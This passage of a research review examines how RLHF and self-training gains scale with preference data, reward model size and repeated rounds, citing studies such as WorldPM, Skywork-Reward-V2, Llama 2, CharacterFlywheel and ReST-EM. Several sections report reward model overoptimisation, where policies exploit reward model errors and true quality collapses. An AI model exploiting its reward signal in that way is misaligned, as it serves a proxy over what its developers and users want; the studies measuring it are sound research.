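| 300,000 | 1.40 | 1.97 | 22 | 500 |
| 300 million | 1.75 | 3.05 | 707 | 500,000 |
| R² of the fit | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |

The results rule out linear and square-root growth, but they barely distinguish the plain logarithm from the root-log form, because the two formulas, once matched at both ends of this range, never differ by more than about 4 percent of the total rise. With noisy labels, a third of which were reversed, the plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). With exact labels and the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the root-log form.

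The choice between the root-log term and the plain logarithm hardly matters to the question of proportional returns, because both grow much more slowly than the number of comparisons. Raising that number 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, multiplies the root-log term by 1.4. At 300,000 comparisons, adding 1 percent more raises the root-log term by 0.04 percent and the plain logarithm by 0.08 percent. Doubling the root-log term from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

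The measured gain may have grown more than 1.4-fold, because each fitted curve also has a free constant. The factor p has a similar effect on the theoretical limit, which would rise 1.8-fold between 600 and 300,000 comparisons if p were 1 in 100.

The theory supports this result less directly than the close fit suggests. In the theoretical model, comparing two answers gives no information about a third, and only p represents how learning from one prompt carries over to others. None of the test answers in the experiment had been compared, so the theorem, applied literally, would predict no gain, and the gain came from generalisation. The answers' scores didn't follow a bell curve exactly either, and in the four prompts the team examined they were skewed towards low scores. So the root-log law is an empirical formula that a simple model helps to explain, and a reward model that generalised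 differently could follow a different formula.

The proxies also trained for one pass, in batches of 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update of the network and the largest allowed 500. The curve therefore reflects the number of training steps as well as the amount of data. Instead of training a policy, the experiment selected answers from a fixed pool or, as an idealised form of reinforcement learning, gave higher-scoring answers more weight. The developer also chose all the pairs in advance, whereas in practice the results of early comparisons can guide the choice of later ones.

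The result closest to linear comes from a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues, who trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions, with up to 40 solutions per question, each marked right or wrong. For a dataset of a given size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question. They describe the improvement as nearly linear in the number of questions. But that number varied only eightfold, and accuracy was already well above zero at the low end, so a straight line over that range doesn't mean that doubling the questions doubled the accuracy.

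### Which preferences improve with more data

Human preferences vary from person to person, unlike the consistent preferences of a gold model. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba and Fudan University looked for scaling laws in human votes. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one, and trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They measured the loss on three kinds of test.

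In adversarial tests, where one answer looks good but contains a planted error or misses the question, the loss fell as a power law of the amount of data for all three model sizes. In objective tests, such as mathematics and code, one answer is provably correct. With more data, the 72B model improved steadily on all of these, the 7B model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 1.5B model improved on none. In subjective tests, which are based on which answer particular people or an AI judge preferred, more data soon stopped helping at every size, and in some cases the loss rose.

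Wang and colleagues suspect that style is responsible. Early in training, the reward model relied heavily on length. It was right 82 percent of the time when the preferred answer was the longer one, but only 57 percent when it was the shorter one. As training continued, accuracy on the shorter preferred answers rose roughly with the logarithm of the data, while accuracy on the longer ones stayed about the same. The model became less biased toward length, and then lost points on tests whose judges liked long answers. This explanation fits the results of the crowd-sourced tests, which changed a lot after the team corrected for style. It fits less well with a test labelled by trained annotators, where the correction made little difference and more data still brought no improvement.

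How much training data is useful depends on how the results are judged. When the 72B reward model picked the best of 256 answers, its picks scored highest on one chat benchmark after it had trained on 600,000 pairs. On another benchmark, whose instructions call for concise answers, scores kept improving up to 10 million pairs.

In the same paper, agreement with ordinary users improved slowly as the amount of preference data grew. The team also trained 7B reward models on three standard preference datasets, without the forum votes. The models trained on 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs agreed with users' choices 63.3, 63.2 and 66.2 percent of the time. The largest dataset had over a hundred times as many pairs as the smallest, and its model's margin over the 50 percent expected by chance was about a fifth larger. The datasets come from different sources, so this comparison doesn't isolate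 the effect of size. Users also disagree with each other, which keeps the highest possible agreement well below 100 percent.

Forum votes can partly replace purpose-made labels. On the benchmark that asks for conciseness, a 7B reward model trained first on votes and then on 7,000 labelled pairs chose answers scoring 70.3, compared with 67.9 for a model trained only on 100,000 labelled pairs. The benefit of training on votes first shrank on this benchmark as the labelled data grew, from 4.4 points with 7,000 pairs to 2.2 with 800,000.

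### Better labels

Adding more comparisons may not improve a reward model if nobody checks them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking them. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data did not improve the reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs from that early version, or 1.8 percent of it, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

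Annotators first verified a small set of pairs, and language models then labelled more, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. In each cycle, the team looked for new pairs resembling those that the current reward model got wrong. Finally, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions of pairs without human help. Reversing the labels of the rejected pairs and adding them to the training data raised the 8B model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

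In a smaller test of the first cycle, filtering by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. The gain from human labels also depended on how the annotators worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels added 0.4 points. With a description of what a good answer should contain, they added 1.1. When the same annotators could also use search engines and AI assistants, and had to verify facts and run code, their labels added 3.2 points, eight times the gain from the most basic setup, although each label presumably took longer to make.

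A few wrong labels can also do disproportionate damage. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 reactions from real conversations with chatbots, such as a user pointing out a mistake. Some users had complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. An automatic check found and corrected 572 such cases, 0.3 percent of the data. The corrections raised the 4B reward model's accuracy at recognising proper refusals from 29 to 90 percent, but lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right one, from 97 to 72 percent. More data raised overall accuracy, and for a given amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users gave better reward models. That is hard to reconcile with any law in which M is the only measure of feedback.

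### Larger reward models

Liu and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on the same 26 million pairs. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the versions built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored 70.9 with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 with 1.7 billion, 77.8 with 4 billion and 79.3 with 8 billion. The largest had thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest and made 29 percent fewer errors. An 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 85.8. Switching from Qwen3 to Llama 3.1 therefore raised the score more than increasing the Qwen3 model from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and a scaling curve measured in one model family may not carry over to another.

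A reward model can be pretrained at scale without any human labels. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, and only afterwards finetuned it on human rankings. The pretraining loss fell as the number of parameters to the power −0.0425 and as compute to the power −0.0342. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 8 percent, and halving the loss would take about 600 million times as much. The exponents are as small as those for pretraining language models.

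Developers care about how much the policy improves. Dou and colleagues trained four policies using their 1.8B and 7B reward models and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. The table gives the gain over the untrained policy, in points, and the elasticity of that gain with respect to reward model size.

| Policy | Gain with 1.8B reward model | Gain with 7B reward model | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
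| InternLM3 8B | 6.1 | 6.7 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 9.0 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.4 | 6.0 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.1 | 6.0 | 0.29 |

All four elasticities are far below 1, but they are rough estimates because each cell has only one run. Consistent with the earlier finding that larger policies gain less from RLHF, the 32B Qwen policy gained less than the 7B one with the small reward model. With the larger reward model, the two gained the same. Part of the shrinking return in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from holding the reward model fixed while the policy grew. These reward models were also given a reference answer to each prompt during training, which makes judging easier than usual.

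The two reward models had performed about equally on tests of preference accuracy, so those tests missed a difference that mattered in training. In Hou and colleagues' runs, the larger reward model improved reasoning scores but produced clearly worse policies for general chat. They suggest that it overfitted noise in the human preferences.

### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Most comparisons improve a reward model very little, because it can already predict the label or because the two answers are nearly the same. A developer can instead collect labels for the pairs expected to be most informative. If this only cuts the number of labels needed by a fixed factor, the scaling curve shifts sideways and keeps its shape, but if the saving grows with the amount of data, the curve becomes steeper.

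*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving of the first kind. Thirty language models answered each prompt, and a reward model that estimated its own uncertainty selected two answers for a judge, again a language model, to compare. Datasets made this way matched or beat conventionally collected ones with as little as a sixth of the labels. Pairs chosen for a large expected difference in quality gave the best results, ahead of pairs chosen purely for uncertainty. A sixfold saving cuts labelling costs substantially, but under the root-log law, collecting six times as many labels would improve quality only slightly, since going from 60,000 comparisons to 360,000 raises the root-log term by only 8 percent.

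*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, that a 9-billion-parameter policy trained with fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched conventional RLHF with 200,000. The system updated the policy and reward model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which of two answers would be preferred, and the system requested feedback on the pair for which their predictions differed most.

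The team then fitted a curve to each method's win rate w against the starting model after n comparisons:

w = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^−b

By extrapolation, a million chosen comparisons are projected to match a billion conventional ones. If the saving stayed fixed at tenfold, a million chosen comparisons would match only ten million conventional ones. For the saving to grow from tenfold to a thousandfold, the exponent b has to be about 2.2 times as large as under the conventional method.

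Whether that counts as a change of exponent depends on how output is measured. In this formula, the share of comparisons that the policy loses falls as a power law. Once the policy wins most comparisons, each halving of that share corresponds to about 0.7 more points of reward, so reward grows as the logarithm of n, with slope b. The projected improvement would roughly double the reward gained from each tenfold increase in feedback, but each tenfold increase would still add only as much as the one before.

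Even the doubling is uncertain. The estimate for conventional RLHF with a billion labels extrapolates 5,000 times beyond the largest run. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the feedback and judged the results, so some of the win rate may reflect that model's quirks. Asghari and colleagues also changed two things at once, because their method chose which pairs to label and drew them from the improving policy instead of the original one. A version that picked pairs at random from the current policy already did much better than conventional training.

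Drawing new answers from the policy as it improves may affect the shape of the curve more than choosing which pairs to compare. In the MIT model, choosing pairs adaptively could raise the gain by at most a factor of √2 when M is large, because an answer nobody has seen is still a random draw, however the developer picks it. That limit assumes a fixed stock of answers. It no longer applies when the policy improves between comparisons, because the new answers come from a better distribution.

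## Repeated rounds of RLHF with new human feedback

To have people compare answers from a policy as it improves, a developer has to repeat the whole RLHF procedure, which is called iterated RLHF. Most implementations still collect preferences only once, from fixed policies, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). But Anthropic was using repeated rounds by 2022 and Meta by 2023, and a controlled experiment has since measured the effect of four rounds.

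### How new comparisons restore the gain

Each round repeats the steps of ordinary RLHF, but people compare answers from the current policy. The developer retrains the reward model on these comparisons, usually together with the old ones, and then trains the policy against it. The resulting policy generates the answers for the next round.

The new comparisons help because they cover different answers from the earlier ones. The starting model wrote few answers that deserved high scores, so, as Chaudhari and colleagues explain, the first reward model is unreliable for high-scoring answers. Training pushes the policy toward those answers. After one round, the policy often writes the kind of answer that the reward model overrated. People mark it down, and the next reward model learns from the correction.

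Repeated rounds would help even if the reward model made no errors. Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve and people can always pick the best answer. The best of 40 answers from a fixed policy averages 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. A developer could instead collect 10 answers, train the policy until its average answer is as good as the best of them, and repeat with the new policy. Each round would gain about 1.5 standard deviations, so four rounds would gain 6.2 from the same total of 40 answers. In this idealised case, gains grow linearly with the number of rounds and the amount of feedback.

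A policy's answers soon become less varied and harder for people to tell apart, contrary to what the calculation assumes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes Anthropic's early work on a 52-billion-parameter assistant, reports that RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied. To offset this, the researchers collected comparisons from several versions at once. Their final reward model predicted people's choices 74 percent of the time on answers from the initial model, 70 percent on answers that an earlier reward model had selected (usually the best of 16), and 67 percent on answers from RLHF policies.

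*Llama 2* (2023) reports the same trend in Meta's chat models. As the models improved, annotators rated a sharply higher share of response pairs as nearly equal. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 81 percent of the pairs with a clear winner but on only 55 percent of the near-ties, barely better than chance. Comparisons from late rounds therefore probably improve the reward model less than those from early rounds.

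### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a controlled experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. They measured the gold score on 2,000 instructions that neither model had trained on.

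In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept positive scores even at similar KL. The gold score for a given KL also rose from round to round, and the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed. But the gains shrank, and for most methods they began to level off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained in every configuration. In all four rounds, the distribution of the reward model's scores diverged from the gold model's again at high KL, which the average scores partly hid.

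Wolf and colleagues tested training the reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on a mixed sample of constant size from all the rounds so far, and on all the comparisons so far. Training on all of them worked best, especially at KL values between 50 and 200.

The two methods that keep the amount of data constant are better evidence about the effect of repeating rounds. Their round-four reward models had no more training data than the round-one model, yet the collapse did not return, so the improvement must come from which answers the gold model compared. Pooling improves results further, but this extra benefit may come from having 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000.

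Pooling the comparisons also makes gains likely to shrink somewhat with each round. The second round doubles the total number of comparisons, the third adds half, and the fourth adds a third. If quality grew with the logarithm of that total, as it roughly does when the policy is fixed, these three rounds would add 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 units. Pooling can't fully explain the shrinking gains, because gains also levelled off for most methods that did not enlarge the training set.

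The team also tried combining reward models, which takes less compute than pooling data. They averaged the scores of all the reward models trained so far, averaged the models' parameters, or used the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, combining them was not significantly better than using only the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest performed nearly as well as pooling the data by round four.

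Theory gives little reason to expect constant gains from this procedure. Wolf and colleagues connect it to work on models whose predictions change the data they later train on. Under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges to a reward model that further rounds would leave unchanged, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. So even when those conditions hold, the changes to the reward model would shrink toward zero. RLHF generally doesn't meet the conditions, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy.

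### Restarting or continuing the policy

At the start of each round, a developer can restart from the supervised model or continue from the latest policy. Restarting was the safest choice in the four-round experiment. Policies that continued had usually overoptimised in round one, overoptimised again in round two, and had average gold scores of zero or below in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied, which gives reinforcement learning few distinct answers to choose between.

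They also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters. The average score then rose steadily but stayed below the score with restarts, and the most overoptimised seeds never recovered. Blending worked much better with the larger reward model.

If each round restarts from the same point, later rounds need more training because they must regain the earlier improvements before adding to them. In the best case, the gain from a single run is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Ten rounds that each add the same gain would then take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times the steps of the first round, while a policy that could safely continue from the previous round would need only 10 times as many. With restarts, the total gain would thus grow roughly as the square root of the total training steps, even if nothing else went wrong.

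Google DeepMind's experiments with a 9-billion-parameter policy suggest that continuing to train the same models as new feedback arrives can work. Asghari and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that restarted the policy and the reward model after every 25,600 comparisons and trained them on all the feedback so far. They note that shorter intervals give better results, but that the repeated retraining then takes a lot of compute. Their main method instead updated the existing models after every 64 comparisons, without restarting them.

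Asghari and colleagues write that earlier methods of this kind tend to "tank" after some number of updates. In their basic update, an answer's reward is its predicted chance of beating the alternative, minus one half, so training discourages the worse answer as strongly as it encourages the better one. They added a small positive constant to every reward so that training encourages more strongly than it discourages, and the collapse disappeared. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate also dealt with the collapse, but gave worse results.

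The two experiments differ in policy size, reward model size and training method, so comparing them can't establish why one continued policy failed and the other succeeded. The timing of feedback is a plausible reason. In the four-round experiment, the policy trained for 6,000 steps before anyone compared its new answers, which was long enough for it to collapse. In DeepMind's experiment, the reward model received new comparisons before the policy had changed much.

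Anthropic and Meta both restarted, but this did not fully protect Meta from the effects of earlier rounds, because each version learned from answers that previous versions had written. Up to the third version, Meta finetuned only on answers from the version just before, and the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best answers from all earlier versions. *Llama 2* reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures for the improvement.

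### Anthropic's weekly retraining

Anthropic collected 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness from its initial model and 52,000 from a version that chose among several answers. It then gathered 22,000 more from RLHF policies over about five weeks, retraining roughly once a week. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final policies to those trained without the last batch of data. But the final policies were trained on about 20 percent more data and with better settings, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers had also improved.

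They therefore ran a fairer test with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the initial model, and the other was an even mixture from the initial model, the selected answers and the RLHF policies. They trained a policy on each dataset with identical settings, and crowdworkers preferred the one trained on the mixture. The four-round experiment had no such test of 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy against 4,000 spread over four rounds. The crowdworkers' preference is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful for training. It doesn't show whether the fifth week of retraining helped as much as the first, because the test combines all the weeks into one dataset.

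### Five versions of Llama 2

Meta collected 14 weekly batches of human comparisons for Llama 2 and trained five successive RLHF versions. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, about 45 times as many. The last seven batches contained 80 percent of the 1.4 million total. Even if every version had improved by the same amount, the gain per comparison would probably have fallen steeply.

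The gain per round is also hard to work out, because Meta kept changing the procedure. Annotators wrote harder prompts over time. Meta trained the first four versions only to imitate the answers that the reward model ranked highest, and added PPO after that. The outcome also varied with the judge. Meta's own reward models scored the chat model above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version won more than 60 percent of the time against ChatGPT. Human judges compared only the finished model, and only on helpfulness. It won 36 percent of those comparisons, tied 31.5 percent and lost 32.5 percent.

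Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, with new annotations in each (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, which fits the later finding that pooling works best, but trained the policy with DPO on only the latest batches. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had also pooled its data, retraining the reward model on feedback from both of its rounds, for a task in which people asked agents to build towers of objects.

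### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Labs now seem to publish very little about how much each round of preference training helps. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) is a detailed exception, covering 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the first seven versions mostly in-house and released the other eight to the public between August 2024 and April 2025.

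The model's win rate against GPT-4o with human judges rose from 37.4 percent for version 3 to 46.2 percent for version 7. That is a gain of about 0.36 points on the scale of the reward formula over four versions, or 0.09 per version. In direct comparisons, people preferred each new version to its predecessor only 50.2 to 52.5 percent of the time. The reward models overestimated this progress in every round, predicting 53.6 to 57.6 percent.

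The model improved much faster at following its character's instructions. The table shows how often it broke them in mildly adversarial conversations, as judged by a language model.

| Version | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations (%) | 26.6 | 22.6 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 5.8 |

These results show no sign of diminishing returns, at least in proportional terms. The largest relative reductions in violations, 38 and 45 percent, came with versions 6 and 7. But annotators had also rewritten answers that broke the instructions, so the model learned from corrected examples as well as preferences. On a broader test, violations fell only from about 27 to 16 percent over all 15 versions.

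After the launch, Nie and colleagues compared versions by giving them to randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight public versions increased both how many people engaged and how much each engaged. Here too the gains did not shrink steadily. Version 11 raised engagement per person by 18.2 percent, and version 14 raised it by 11.2 percent and the number of people engaging by 8.8 percent. Meta had meanwhile switched to a better training algorithm and added image generation, which by itself raised the number of people engaging by 1.7 percent at its introduction. Engagement is also a doubtful measure of quality, since people may spend more time with a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with how good its answers are.

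Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred it to its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, but another, trained on internal conversations, preferred it only 43.7 percent of the time. The amount of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Meta concluded that it had overoptimised and decided that the reward model should prefer each later version to its predecessor no more than 65 percent of the time, and ideally 60. This limits the apparent gain to 0.4 to 0.6 points per round on the reward scale, so measured reward can grow at most in proportion to the number of rounds, however much compute Meta spends on each.

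Meta's tests of old reward models show why each round needs new feedback. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two reward models on four successive batches of comparisons from stored conversations.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

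The September model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month. On live conversations from the later batches, it did no better than chance. With three more batches of data, the December model reached about 74 percent accuracy everywhere, but on the September batch it was less than two points more accurate than the September model. Much of the new feedback therefore went into keeping the model accurate as the policy and its conversations changed. This need recurs, and feedback from earlier rounds does little to reduce it.

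In a separate trial, Nie and colleagues isolated the value of recent conversations by training two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The policy trained on recent prompts drew 10.6 percent more engagement per user, a large difference for a change that required no improvement in the training algorithm.

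### What four small rounds leave open

The levelling-off after three rounds is the most direct measurement of returns per round, but it comes from models far smaller than deployed ones. It is unclear why the gains levelled off. The 70-million-parameter reward model may have learned all it could about the gold model's preferences, or the 410-million-parameter policy may have been close to the best answers it could write. The fixed training budget could also be responsible. Each policy restarted from the same supervised model and had 6,000 steps to improve on it, which could have limited its score even with a perfect reward model.

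The collapse at a KL of about 200 also depends on the setup, and a larger reward model or more than 1,000 comparisons would probably change where it happens. Wolf and colleagues chose a small policy partly because the 2022 experiments had found that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve. If the conflicting result from the 2026 story-writing runs is right, a large policy might need new feedback more often.

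Larger reward models could instead shrink the advantage of restarting. Going from 70 to 160 million parameters made blended starting points and combined reward models far more competitive, and the advantage could shrink further at the sizes companies use. The gold model also labeled according to a single, unchanging set of preferences. With human labelers, the growing share of near-ties could make the gains level off sooner, unless developers collect more comparisons in each round, as Meta did for Llama 2.

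## Repeated finetuning on a model's own checked answers

Human comparisons of a model's answers become less informative as the model improves, because the answers become harder to tell apart. In mathematics and programming, a developer can instead check answers with a known solution, a set of tests or a proof checker, then finetune the model on its correct answers and repeat the process. These checks work as well in late rounds as in early ones, and each additional round requires only compute, with no new human labels.

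Later measurements mostly support beren's 2022 guess that the returns from this kind of finetuning generally diminish. On a fixed set of problems, most of the improvement comes in the first two or three rounds, and further rounds can make the model worse. The main exception is a set of small models whose gains can accelerate when they are trained on steadily longer problems.

### STaR and ReST-EM

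*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, describes an early version of the loop. One round has four steps:

1. The developer shows the model a few worked examples, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every problem.
2. The developer keeps the reasoning that ended in the correct answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the developer reveals the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it.
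4. The developer finetunes the original model on both sets of reasoning and uses the result for the next round.

Each round finetunes the original model again, so improvements carry over only through the better data that the improved model writes. The process needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, a 2019 model, couldn't start the loop even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses is right half the time, so the check keeps bad reasoning along with good.

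Singh and colleagues introduced ReST-EM in 2023. It samples several answers to each problem and keeps all the correct ones. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, sampling ten answers instead of one raises the chance of getting at least one correct answer to train on from 10 to 65 percent.

### Why easy problems fill the training data

Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems in four equal groups and samples ten answers to each problem. The table shows what the developer would keep in an average round.

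| Chance that an answer is correct | Correct answers kept | Share of the training data | Problems (of 250) with no correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,250 | 59.6% | 0 |
| 50% | 1,250 | 33.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 250 | 6.6% | 87 |
| 1% | 25 | 0.7% | 226 |

Most of the data comes from the easiest group of problems, where the model has the least to learn. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the KL divergence of its correct answers from its usual answers is ln(1/p), which is 0.11 for the easiest problems and 4.6 for the hardest. Training on the easiest group therefore mostly repeats what the model already does. Of the hardest problems, 226 add nothing because they have no correct answer to imitate.

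If the round raises the chances of a correct answer to 95, 65 and 20 percent in the top three groups and leaves the hardest group at 1 percent, the next round keeps a fifth more answers. Only 25 of the answers kept still come from the hardest group.

*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real data, sampling ten answers to each of about 8,300 medical exam questions from the MedQA benchmark. Most of the correct answers were to easy questions, and even a 7-billion-parameter model got all ten answers wrong on more than 500 questions. The check was also weak on hard questions. A model guessing at random among four options has a 94 percent chance of picking the right letter at least once in ten tries, so some of the reasoning that passed was probably wrong.

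### Gains from round to round

Three studies report enough rounds to show the shape of the returns.

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) held the amount of data constant, so that a growing dataset couldn't explain the gains. In each round, the latest model wrote ten solutions to every training problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The team selected 2,000 correct solutions, at most one per problem, and discarded the previous round's data. Unlike STaR, their method finetunes the latest model further in each round. They also ran the procedure on programming-contest problems, with 1,000 solutions per round.

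Zhong and colleagues compared STaR (apparently without the step that reveals answers) and ReST-EM with their own method, HSIR, which recovers training data from failed attempts. A model sometimes reaches the correct answer partway through its reasoning and then switches to a wrong one. HSIR cuts the reasoning off where the correct answer appears and has the model give its final answer from there. About 70 percent of the medical questions with no correct solution had at least one attempt of this kind. HSIR also removes solutions with repetitive reasoning. The researchers averaged the results over Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on MedQA and GSM8K.

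In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite correct mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They trained it separately to shorten proofs, to split them into more independent parts, and to make them rely on fewer named theorems. They used Lean to reject faulty rewrites and a formula to score the rest, then trained the model on pairs of better and worse rewrites with a variant of DPO. The scores below are the average improvement per proof when the model gets 16 attempts.

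| Method and task | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, Prune, Train: Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K (% correct) | 41.9 | 52.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Think, Prune, Train: Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K (% correct) | 66.4 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | – |
| Think, Prune, Train: Gemma 2 9B, programming (% correct) | 5.1 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 | – |
| STaR: three Qwen2.5 models (% correct) | 62.45 | 64.31 | 65.06 | 64.82 | – |
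| ReST-EM: same models (% correct) | 62.45 | 67.15 | 69.02 | 69.73 | – |
| HSIR: same models (% correct) | 62.45 | 69.16 | 70.68 | 71.33 | – |
| ImProver 2: steps removed | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| ImProver 2: independent parts added | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| ImProver 2: named theorems removed | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – |

On GSM8K, the first round produced two thirds of the 2B model's total gain and over 90 percent of the 9B model's. The 2B model's gains also shrink when measured by errors, with the four rounds removing 18, 7, 2 and 2 percent of those remaining. Its last two gains amount to about four questions each on a test of 500, so they may be partly noise. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 78.6 to 91.5 percent, but it had only one round, so its result doesn't show how the gains would have continued.

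Part of the first gain probably had little to do with reasoning. Costello and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it also matched the expected format, and finetuning the 2B model on its own unchecked answers already raised its score from 41.9 to 45.1 percent. Checking the answers accounted for most of the remaining improvement. Pass@20, the share of problems for which at least one of 20 sampled answers is correct, fell from 76.0 to 71.6 percent with unchecked answers and rose to 83.0 percent with checked ones.

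After that first round, pass@20 barely changed, ending at 83.2 percent after the fourth. Later rounds made the 2B model more reliable on problems it could already solve within 20 tries, but helped it solve hardly any new ones. If the training problems behave like the test problems, the supply of useful new data has nearly run out by then.

A weaker filter can still help when no reliable check is available. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve at Web Agent Tasks*, Patel, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2024) had a 72-billion-parameter model browse websites, then discarded attempts that ended in an error or that the model judged a failure. This left 58 of 812 attempts, and about 43 percent of those had succeeded, compared with 7 percent of all attempts. One round of finetuning on data built from such attempts raised the completion rate by up to 31 percent in relative terms.

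### Repeating a round or enlarging it

Although the gains shrink, several rounds work better than one large round. The 2B model scored 51.6 percent on GSM8K after a single round with 6,000 of its own correct solutions, and 56.9 percent after three rounds with 2,000 each. Zhong and colleagues made a similar comparison, keeping the total number of sampled answers equal. One round with 30 answers per problem raised average accuracy by 5.0 points, while three rounds of ReST-EM with ten answers per problem in each round raised it by 7.3.

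Those three rounds give a rough estimate of the multiplication factor k within the loop. In this experiment, ReST-EM restarted from the base model each round, so later gains had to come from better data. The gains were 4.7, 1.9 and 0.7 points, and each later gain was about 0.4 times the one before. At a constant k of 0.4, the total gain would approach 7.8 points, and it had already reached 7.3 after three rounds. This k also reflects the shrinking number of problems left to learn from.

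The decline can go further than a constant k would suggest. When Zhong and colleagues extended the 1.5B model's training on MedQA to five rounds, accuracy under STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell, and they suspect overfitting to easy problems was the cause. HSIR kept improving, but by less each round. Shifting data towards hard problems therefore seems to postpone the decline, although the evidence is from one model on one task. HSIR also filters out repetitive reasoning. After one round on this task, recovering failed attempts alone raised accuracy from 41.6 to 44.5 percent, the filter alone raised it to 42.7, and both together raised it to 45.3.

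Before the first round, each of these models had also been trained on 1,000 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. In a separate test, a 3B model wrote its own starting examples, with only three of R1's as a guide. Its starting accuracy on MedQA was almost the same (48.7 percent, versus 49.0 with R1's examples), but a round of ReST-EM then added 1.1 points instead of 6.2, and HSIR added 1.5 instead of 6.7. Most of the apparent self-improvement in this case thus depended on R1's examples.

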